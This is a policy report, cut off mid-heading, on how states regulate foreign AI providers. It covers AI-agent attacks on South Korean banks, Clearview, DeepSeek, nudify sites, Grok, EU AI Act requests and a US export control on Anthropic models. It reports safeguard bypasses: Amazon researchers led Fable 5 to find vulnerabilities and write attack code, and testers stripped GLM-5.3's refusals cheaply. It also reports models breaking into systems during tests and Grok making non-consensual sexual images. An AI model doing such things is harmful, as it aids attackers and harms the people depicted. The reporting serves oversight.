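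Fine-tuning makes a model file harder to recognise. An investigator can normally identify a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, but changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Fine-tuning changes a great many weights, as does compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer. An investigator who had both the original and the altered file could compare them weight by weight and would probably see the relationship, because fine-tuning tends to move most weights only slightly. But the owner of the altered file has no duty to hand it over unless a law requires it.

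When a company builds the model into a product, outsiders usually can't see the model file or its name, so they can only study its answers. Odd phrases or characteristic mistakes may point to a particular base model, but this is weak evidence because developers train on text from each other's models. A chatbot that calls itself DeepSeek may be a renamed DeepSeek model, or it may have learned the name from its training data. Distillation is even harder to detect, because the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights.

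The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that an AI model is much harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because companies can adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. They are right about tracing, but a model can be much easier to replace than a radio. DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models without sending engineers out to replace equipment.

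A regulator can also recover some of the information it has lost by asking companies which models they use. DoorDash could list 25 model families because it had an approval process and knew its computing costs. Most large companies probably keep similar records, and disclosure rules for deployers could make such reporting routine. But two congressional committees took seven months to examine three companies, DoorDash's list covered only models above its $5,000 threshold, and private users keep no such lists.

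### Open models available in the EU

Chinese open models may already be violating EU law. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) reports that 97% of these models have permissive licences, 12% disclose basic information about their training data, and 88% are accessible in the EU. If these figures describe the same models, at least 76% were accessible in the EU without that disclosure. The article gives no sample size or method, so the percentages are only a rough indication.

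Cerqueira Da Costa goes too far in treating them as violations that are already visible. The AI Act requires only a summary of the training data, even from open-source providers, and those with older models have until August 2027 to publish it. The duty also applies only to general-purpose models. A count of violations would have to exclude the older and more specialised models, then check whether each remaining provider had published a summary that met the Act's requirements.

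The audit also cannot show that foreign providers withhold summaries of their training data because the EU cannot reach them. Cerqueira Da Costa accuses large Western developers, including Meta, of hiding their training data too, and Meta has offices in the EU. The article also describes DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as entirely beyond the EU's reach, but Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has data centres in Frankfurt. A better test would compare Chinese providers with and without European assets, before and after the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. If only those with assets began to publish summaries, the EU's lack of reach would probably explain why the others had not.

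Finally, the 88% figure measures supply. It does not show how many Europeans used the models, or for what.

### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

On 30 September 2026, Shinhan Bank, one of South Korea's largest, confirmed a data breach that had exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank reported 89. By 6 October, at least seven institutions and 68,000 people were known to be affected, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*.

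On 14 October the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, raised the count to 16 firms attacked and about 100,000 records exposed. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) lists four banks, four savings banks and eight other businesses, including lenders, a payment company and two cryptocurrency firms. The regulator suspected that AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, were involved.

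More firms reported break-ins later that month, including the cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb. By 5 November the regulator had counted 40 incidents at 37 companies since the end of September, with more than 470,000 records leaked and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen from the firms themselves. It said customers' money was safe. In October the regulator said the leaks included names and national identification numbers, but The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) reports it saying in November that they included neither. The November statement cannot be true of every incident, because Shinhan had already reported that its leaked data included names.

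CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) gives the best account of the attacker's tools. Researchers at the American security firm found online folders that the attacker had left open, which contained configuration files and session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The attacker had used ARTEX, a tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer had published it as open-source software earlier in the year, with a notice not to use it against live systems. ARTEX has to connect to a separate AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

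The attacker's main model was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Claude Code can run other companies' models in place of Claude, and the attacker also used it in separate sessions with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model from xAI. It is unclear which model ran in the attacker's other Claude Code sessions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). Claims Journal reports that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data, but does not give the answer.

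CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money. In one session, the attacker asked for help with a résumé that gave an age of 26 and an address in Guangdong province. But the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make them 19, and the details may be false. A man who answered a call to a phone number in the report said he knew nothing about the matter.

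### What the Korean authorities could act on

The components of the attack were spread over several countries, and Korea had very different amounts of power over each.

| Component | Probable location | What Korea could do |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | China, unconfirmed | Investigate, but arrest only with foreign help or if the person travels |
| ARTEX | A public code-sharing site | Ask the site to remove it, though copies would remain |
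| DeepSeek and GLM | China, or wherever someone hosts them | Ask for records, with little power to compel an answer |
| Grok and Claude Code | United States | Ask the companies or the US authorities for records |
| The financial firms | South Korea | Inspect them, order repairs, impose penalties and question executives |

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes duties on AI companies and carries small fines, so it gave the authorities little to use against a criminal abroad. A safety rule for Korean model developers would have made no difference either, because none of the models CrowdStrike named was Korean.

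The police set up a team of 28 investigators. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that by 8 October they had identified 28 internet addresses linked to the attacks, most of which hid the attacker's real location. The financial authorities had traced addresses to at least 12 countries. The investigation was still under way at the end of October.

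The police did better against suspects in Korea. In October they announced that they had broken up a group that allegedly used AI tools to break into 60 organisations and stole 8.2 million records from more than 90, including hospitals and private schools. That is about 80 times as many records as had leaked from the 16 financial firms by mid-October. The police had seven suspects and were holding the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The group's use of AI did not prevent the police from identifying suspects, but the comparison isn't perfect, because the group had been active for about a year and had demanded money from 38 victims, which gave the police more to follow.

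In the bank case, CrowdStrike recovered far more about how the attacker worked than investigators usually learn from a break-in, because AI tools keep detailed histories and the attacker had failed to protect them. This seems to contradict Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, who said in *Fines won't fix problem* (Lee, 2026) that AI agents leave almost no traces. A more careful criminal would have protected the histories, but each request to a remote model also reaches a company that may keep its own records. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, the reseller might also have evidence, but the Korean police could use it only if they found the reseller and persuaded it to cooperate.

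The regulator had the most power over the financial firms. It inspected 555 of them and found deficiencies at 130, or 23%. Common problems were missing security updates, poor oversight of systems that manufacturers no longer supported, no round-the-clock monitoring, and weak access controls on externally connected systems. It then said it would inspect 580 firms by the end of November and hold chief executives responsible for serious negligence. Parliament questioned the heads of the five largest commercial banks.

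Many of these powers were not new. *당근·채찍 썼지만 무용지물…금융당국 'AI 해킹' 감독망 구멍* (최, 2026) describes regulators' repeated security meetings since 2025 and their use of both sanctions and incentives, but firms still had basic faults. The regulator's chairman admitted in October that the government's early response to AI-assisted attacks had been inadequate. Korea could correct this failure of ordinary domestic supervision without help from Beijing or Washington.

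Lim doubts that higher fines would help much, because the firms are victims too and many cannot defend themselves against such attacks alone. He wants the government to build a shared defence system. His argument is reasonable for small firms facing an unfamiliar attack, but less convincing as an excuse for failing to install security updates.

One domestic rule may have made defence harder. Since 2013, when a cyberattack paralysed several banks and broadcasters, financial firms have had to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. This limits what an intruder can reach but also prevents firms from using outside AI services to detect attacks. Regulators allowed narrow, temporary exemptions in June 2026. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) reports that in November they announced a plan, due by early 2027, to replace the rule in stages with AI-based security. Hwang Suk-jin, a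 professor of information security at Dongguk University, warned that every new outside connection gives hackers another way in. He would prefer to vary the degree of separation by how sensitive each system is. Firms that still lack basic monitoring would be poor candidates for early release from the rule.

### Did foreign models cause the harm?

The two American chairmen cite the Korean attacks as an early warning about Chinese models. A regulator mainly needs to know how much less harm there would have been if those models had been unavailable.

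Without DeepSeek and GLM, the attacker would still have had access to Grok, and ARTEX also works with ChatGPT and Claude. The attacks might have been slower or fewer, because American companies can refuse requests and close accounts. They would not necessarily have stopped, since the attacker had used Grok for at least part of the work. If American companies had instead shut the attacker out completely, DeepSeek, the main model, would still have been available. The records therefore show that Chinese models played the largest role, but not that the attacks required them. To determine that, investigators would need to know which requests each model refused and which answers led to a successful break-in.

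The sector's 23% deficiency rate also does not show that weak security caused the breaches. If deficiencies made no difference, about four of the 16 breached firms would still be expected to have one. If 14 or 15 of them had one, weak security would explain a great deal. The regulator's published totals do not include this number, although its inspectors should be able to produce it.

Criminals could break into Korean financial firms before AI agents existed, as in the 2013 attack, but AI probably increased the number of firms that one person could attack. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told reporters that AI had let one human target many organisations in a very short time. That fits the first two weeks of October if one attacker was behind most of the incidents, which the regulator was still investigating when it announced the 16 cases. It would be a mistake to attribute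 all 37 firms in the November count to the same person and models, since some of those firms may have found old intrusions only because everyone had started looking.

On this evidence, AI assistance probably increased the scale of the attacks, and poor security probably made some of them easier. The case for blaming Chinese models in particular is weaker, because the attacker could choose among several suppliers. That choice is also a problem for Korea, because all the named models were foreign and Korea would have needed cooperation from both China and the United States to cut off the attacker's access.

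A second campaign suggests that the method was not unique to one person. At the end of October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a group linked to China that had used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. It used one of its control servers to target at least 14 countries in 11 days. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and no government had publicly confirmed its findings. But CrowdStrike again had direct evidence, because the server had intermittently exposed transcripts of the agents' work.

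Researchers could examine both campaigns in detail because the attackers were careless, so the known cases are not a fair sample of misuse. Someone who runs an altered model on a private machine and doesn't share the files is much less likely to appear in a security firm's report. Altering a model is cheap. The House chairmen cite an assessment in which testers cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. In July the Homeland Security Committee reported, without giving figures, that a federally funded research centre had found extremists increasingly turning to models without safeguards.

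## Enforcement cases against AI providers abroad

The Korean police had to look for an unidentified attacker. Regulators have an easier start when the foreign provider is a company with an address and a product on public sale. Several regulators have issued orders to such companies since 2021, and the responses have ranged from open refusal to a corrected product in a little over ten weeks.

### Clearview AI

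Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs from websites and social media and sells police forces a search engine that matches the faces in them. An officer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared. The database holds tens of billions of images, including pictures of many Europeans that Clearview collected without asking their permission.

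The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company outside the EU if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. On that basis, the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it had obeyed the first decision, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop unlawfully using their residents' data.

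Clearview says it has no office and no customers in the EU, and its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Austrian privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that Clearview had ignored the EU authorities. None of those authorities is known to have collected any money. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, calls the case a test of the EU's tools for enforcing the GDPR and says it is going badly so far.

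But an unpaid fine does not by itself show that a regulator lacks reach. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises companies with large offices in Dublin, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines. It has received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only when a court confirms them, which can take years. Unlike Clearview, which has no property in the EU, Google has property in Ireland that a court could eventually seize.

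Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. This time Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had lacked jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies whose work fell outside the regulation. A higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it in October 2026.

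*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three issues before the court. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour. The second is whether, if not, its work relates to monitoring by its customers. If it does, the third is whether serving foreign governments takes the work outside UK law, as Clearview argues. Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, replies that only governments can claim that kind of protection.

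All three issues concern jurisdiction to prescribe. Even after winning on all three, the Commissioner would still have to collect the money from a company whose assets are in the United States, where the courts are unlikely to help.

Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This is plausible because photographs copied from the internet are not usually labelled with the nationality of the people in them, which makes the data hard to separate by region. The Brussels effect would normally push a company with this problem to follow the strictest rules, but Clearview sells nothing in the EU, so the problem gives it a strong reason to refuse.

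The Dutch authority and noyb have both targeted the people who run Clearview. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and extradition from the United States would be unlikely if American law does not treat the conduct as a crime. As with Lieutenant Demons of the *Lotus*, the threat becomes serious if a manager travels to Europe.

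American courts have had more effect on Clearview, though not much more success in getting it to pay. The company agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide, to settle a suit under an Illinois privacy law. In a separate class action, it offered the people in its photographs a share of the company's value because it had little cash. A US appeals court threw out that deal in July 2026, and Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* quotes the judges calling some of the deal's benefits "meager".

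European police forces can no longer use Clearview without legal risk. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using it unlawfully, and needed no help from abroad. The fines appear to have changed nothing for Europeans whose faces are in the database, since other countries' police can still search for them.

### DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek offers a chatbot app and also publishes its models' weights. The app sends every conversation to the company's servers in China. In 2025, authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against the app on data protection grounds. DeepSeek had no office in any of the three countries.

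Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The next day, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. People who had already installed the app could at first keep using it.

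DeepSeek was later more cooperative with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which had opened a case because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it can produce false information. The authority closed the case in January 2026, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. The company had apparently decided that Italian users were worth some effort, or at least that clearer warnings would be easy to add.

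South Korea won more concessions from DeepSeek, and sooner. Its privacy regulator also sent questions at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local agent, admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, and accepted the regulator's advice to suspend new downloads from 15 February. The regulator then found that the app had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and that a firm affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and wrote a privacy policy for Korean users. Downloads resumed on 28 April, and existing users had been able to use the service throughout.

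The Berlin data protection commissioner tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully transferring German users' data to China or to withdraw its app, and DeepSeek did neither. In June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The law required the two companies to examine her notice and decide what to do, but not to agree with her. Neither company is known to have removed the app from its German store as a result.

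The orders did not affect the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company had released under a licence that let anyone copy and alter them. American cloud companies were offering R1 on their own servers within days. This is a good outcome for data protection, because a German who uses R1 on a German server sends nothing to China. The orders targeted the part of the business that caused the harm. If the authorities had been worried about what the model could help people do, removing the app would have inconvenienced casual users and left everyone else with the same capability.

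### Websites that make sexual images of real people

"Nudify" services turn an ordinary photograph into a fake sexual image of the person in it. Many are built on open-weight image models, and their victims include schoolchildren whose classmates paid a few dollars for the images. The operators often hide behind shell companies, so a regulator may not know which country they are in.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such websites in August 2024, mainly under California's law on unfair business practices. Together the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Some defendants were in the United States, others were in Britain and Estonia, and some had not been identified. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer reachable from California. One American operator had settled for $100,000 and agreed to a permanent ban.

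That is a good result for one city's lawyers, but it did not eliminate the supply. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted 85 nudify websites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. It is unclear how many of those visitors had moved from the sites Chiu shut down.

Clothoff, one of the best-known services, has been much harder to reach. Its registered owner is a company in the British Virgin Islands. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered that company to stop processing Italians' data, and lawyers from a Yale University clinic sued it in New Jersey on behalf of a girl whose classmates had used the service on her photograph. The lawyers believe its operators live in Belarus, and even delivering the court papers was difficult. The main app stores had already banned Clothoff, but people could still use it through its website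 and the messaging service Telegram.

Operators can also return under new names. CrushAI, a group of nudify sites, advertised heavily on Facebook and Instagram, and whenever Meta removed the advertisements, the operator opened new accounts and used new web addresses. In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind the sites in Hong Kong, where that company is based. A private business can bring a claim in the operator's local courts, but a foreign regulator usually can't collect a fine there.

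The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had estimated that about 90% of CrushAI's traffic came from Meta's two networks. If he was right, Meta could have hurt the service more by screening advertisements than any court could by fining it. Indicator found that 62 of the 85 websites it studied relied on Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. MrDeepfakes, the largest site for sharing fake pornographic videos, stayed open through years of criticism and legal threats, then closed in May 2025 after a provider withdrew an essential service.

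Intermediaries do not always enforce even their own rules. Apple and Google forbid nudify apps, but in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 47 in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. Both companies then removed many of them.

Australia's online safety regulator has had some success with operators and intermediaries abroad. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose three nudify services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and by November the company had blocked Australian users. After a warning from the same regulator, the American model-hosting site Hugging Face changed its terms to require people who upload a model to try to limit its misuse. The new terms don't affect copies people already have, but they may make new ones harder to find.

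The regulator was also unusually lucky in the case of Anthony Rotondo, who had posted fake sexual images of Australian women while living in the Philippines. He told the regulator that its removal notice meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident, but he then travelled to Queensland, where police arrested him in October 2023. In 2025 a court ordered him to pay A$343,500.

For this kind of harm, partial enforcement can still help a lot, because few teenagers who find a site closed will install an image model and learn to use it. The AI Omnibus amended the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that make such images without consent, starting on 2 December 2026. The ban gives European authorities a clearer rule to cite but does not help them find an operator in Belarus.

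### Grok as a comparison

xAI, the American company that makes the chatbot Grok, did something similar on a much larger scale, but it was far easier to reach. It had merged in 2025 with the social network X, which has its European headquarters in Dublin, an office in Paris, and advertisers and paying subscribers across Europe.

At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot on 10 and 11 January 2026. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January under its online safety law, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. In February French police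 searched X's Paris office, which was possible because the company had premises in France.

X began to change Grok before any regulator had finished investigating. On 9 January it limited image generation on its platform to paying users, and on 14 January it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so at the start of February.

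The new limits did not solve the problem. When Reuters reporters then tested Grok, it produced sexualised images of them in response to 45 of their first 55 requests, often after they had said that the person in the photograph did not consent. The provider's local assets and revenue seem to have led it to respond quickly, but not to fix the problem fully.

It is also hard to say how much of the response was due to regulators abroad. California's attorney general was investigating xAI at the same time, US senators were asking Apple and Google to remove its apps, and the publicity was bad for a company that sells advertising. A provider with a large public business faces all these pressures, whereas Clothoff's operators face almost none.

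### The EU's first information requests

The AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models let the EU approach many providers at once. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. His firm represents model providers, so he probably knows the requests well but is not a neutral observer.

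The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

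The Commission has not said who received the requests. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a blog post, says the Commission withheld the list because these were only simple requests. It is therefore not public whether any Chinese provider received one, though it seems likely. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The copyright criteria also fitted almost every large Chinese developer. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, found a training summary from only one of them, MiniMax.

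OpenAI and Anthropic are the only recipients whose replies are publicly known. The Commission asked them about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and had sent formal requests by mid-October. The Commission's questions included how many incidents there were and where they affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December a spokesperson said that both companies had replied and that the Commission was assessing the answers, according to a machine-written news item (金融界, 2026, *欧盟委员会称已收到OpenAI和Anthropic答复，正评估两家公司就AI模型侵入其他机构系统事件提供的信息*).

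The Commission may struggle to apply the AI Act even to two companies that cooperate. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say this puts the incidents out of its scope. A Commission spokesman nevertheless said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, the Commission had announced no such measure and no fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

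Limited staff and American politics may both make the European Commission cautious about enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The EU can punish a provider more easily if the provider has assets there, but a powerful home government can retaliate.

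### Who published a training summary

Anyone can look for the training summaries, so they offer a rare chance to see how many companies comply. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reports that only four providers, all with small or open-source models, had published one nearly a year after the duty was introduced. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant. The AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries in the first week of August, when the Commission could begin to impose fines, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* later listed 80.

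The prospect of fines probably explains much of this increase, although companies also released new models in the meantime. The Lab also kept searching for the documents, which its researchers complain are very hard to find, so some of those it found later may already have existed in August.

Chinese providers published eight of the 80 summaries. ByteDance has four, MiniMax two, and Tencent and DeepSeek one each. DeepSeek told the Italian authority in 2025 that European law did not apply to it, but it has since published a summary that only European law requires. The Lab gave DeepSeek's summary a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. The summaries from Tencent and MiniMax scored about as well as OpenAI's.

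This allows a crude comparison of Chinese providers with and without European assets. ByteDance has a large TikTok business in Dublin, and Tencent and Alibaba have data centres in Frankfurt. Of these three, ByteDance and Tencent have published summaries, while the Lab lists none for Alibaba. Of four developers without a comparable European business, MiniMax and DeepSeek have published summaries, while the Lab lists none for Moonshot or Z.ai. The difference between two out of three and two out of four is much too small to support a conclusion.

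The absences are also uncertain. The Lab separately lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary and lack one. All are from Western companies, probably because the Lab has not finished checking Chinese models. The list includes models from Google, IBM, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, so having a European office does not guarantee full compliance. The Lab may be counting too strictly in some cases, since one summary can cover several versions of a model.

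A company within EU regulators' reach can end up answering for model weights developed abroad. Microsoft, for example, published a summary for MAI-DS-R1, its modified version of DeepSeek's R1. If European customers use that version, the Commission can direct its questions to Microsoft, which has thousands of employees in the EU.

The same companies may still have reasons to avoid cooperating with EU regulators. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) notes that about 190 organisations had signed a separate, voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content by August, but none of the leading Chinese model developers had. It argues that signing could cause them trouble at home if China restricts the export of advanced weights, while not signing exposes them to closer scrutiny in Europe. European demand still gives them a reason to cooperate. Siemens, for instance, has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its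 industrial software.

### What predicts compliance

A foreign provider seems more likely to comply if it has assets the regulator can seize, wants to keep the market, or depends on an intermediary that will act against it.

| Case | Local assets | Wish to keep the market | Intermediary that acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview, EU | None | Weak | None | Fines ignored |
| DeepSeek's app, Italy | None | Unclear at first | App stores no longer offered it | Denied that EU law applied; later made commitments |
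| DeepSeek's app, South Korea | None | Strong | App stores no longer offered it | Corrected in about ten weeks |
| DeepSeek's app, Berlin | None | Unclear | None known | Request refused |
| Clothoff, United States | None known | Strong, for the fees | App stores, but the website remained | Hard even to serve papers |
| Grok, Europe | Offices and revenue | Strong | None needed | Quick but incomplete changes |

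A provider may comply with a regulator even if it has no assets in the country, as DeepSeek did when it corrected its app in South Korea. Wanting to keep customers is not enough to make a provider comply. Clothoff wants customers, but it can disobey the authorities and still sell to them. A regulator can use a provider's wish to keep customers only if it can interrupt the sales, and for that it usually needs an intermediary.

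How much a company must change to comply may matter as much as any of these conditions. South Korea asked DeepSeek for a better privacy policy and some changes to its data flows. The European authorities asked Clearview to delete a large part of its only product, and a nudify service that stopped making sexual images of real people would have no business left. An order that requires small changes can succeed against a distant company, but one that would destroy the company will probably fail unless the regulator can force it to comply. Nobody can separate these effects properly, because there are only six cases and several of the conditions tend to occur together.

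None of the table's entries concerns a provider that only publishes weights. Such a provider may have no local assets, no customers and no app store listing. It might still add a document to its website, as DeepSeek did, because that takes little effort. No foreign developer is publicly known to have withdrawn published weights because a regulator ordered it to.

### Cases that nobody hears about

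Published cases understate how often foreign providers comply. Suppose a regulator writes privately to 100 foreign providers and 80 of them fix the problem. It issues public orders to the other 20, and 15 refuse. The published cases would then show a 75% refusal rate, although only 15% of the providers contacted refused.

The EU's requests were selective in this way. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them, and the copyright requests went to those that had published nothing or had not replied. The companies that received a request were therefore already less cooperative than average. If several of them ignore it, that will be weak evidence about providers in general.

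The record of public cases is also biased in the other direction, because regulators rarely open cases against operators they cannot identify or have no hope of reaching, and open none against services they have never noticed. The 85 nudify websites that Indicator counted far outnumber the public orders against such sites. Someone who altered an open-weight model and reposted it under a pseudonym would not appear in any list of refusals, because nobody would have sent them an order.

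The Commission could correct part of this without naming providers. It could publish how many it contacted informally, how many it sent formal requests, how many replied, and how many in each group had an EU office.

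## Policy records: how home rules changed once foreign equivalents existed

A government that cannot regulate a foreign provider can still relax its domestic rules because users have an alternative, or extend them to domestic users of the foreign model. In June 2026 the United States imposed an unusually strict control on an American developer, then lifted it within three weeks. In between, a Chinese competitor released a strong open model, and many commentators connected its release to the lifting of the control.

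### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Taking part was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any power to license models. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected partners who defend computer systems could use it.

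Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got around some of the model's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The government learned of this, and on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) reports that the letter cited the risk of military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models.

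Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access; Anthropic disables both models |
| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service |
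| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts trusted partners from the Mythos 5 controls |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The legal basis was doubtful. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic also objected, but it complied the same day. A government can make a provider comply with an order the provider thinks is wrong when the provider's headquarters, staff and bank accounts are in the country.

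The department had no such power over other models with the same ability. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this ability was "widely available from other models". It later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the attack demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

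Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted its product back on the market. If the results are accurate, most of the substitutes were American, and Commerce could have tried to withdraw those too. Anthropic warned that doing so would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. Even then, the same ability would have remained available through Kimi K2.7.

However, a foreign equivalent existed only for what the Amazon researchers had got out of the model, not for the capability that the safeguards restricted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which was much better at attacking software than anything a Chinese developer had published by June. The government could reasonably have worried that a small bypass would lead to a larger one. Anthropic had said that somebody would probably find a way to unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, although nobody had yet done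 so.

No public record shows that Commerce lifted the controls because Kimi or GLM could do the same work. A new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, is at least as good an explanation. Anthropic trained it before 30 June, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says government evaluators tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

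### Was GLM-5.2 a response?

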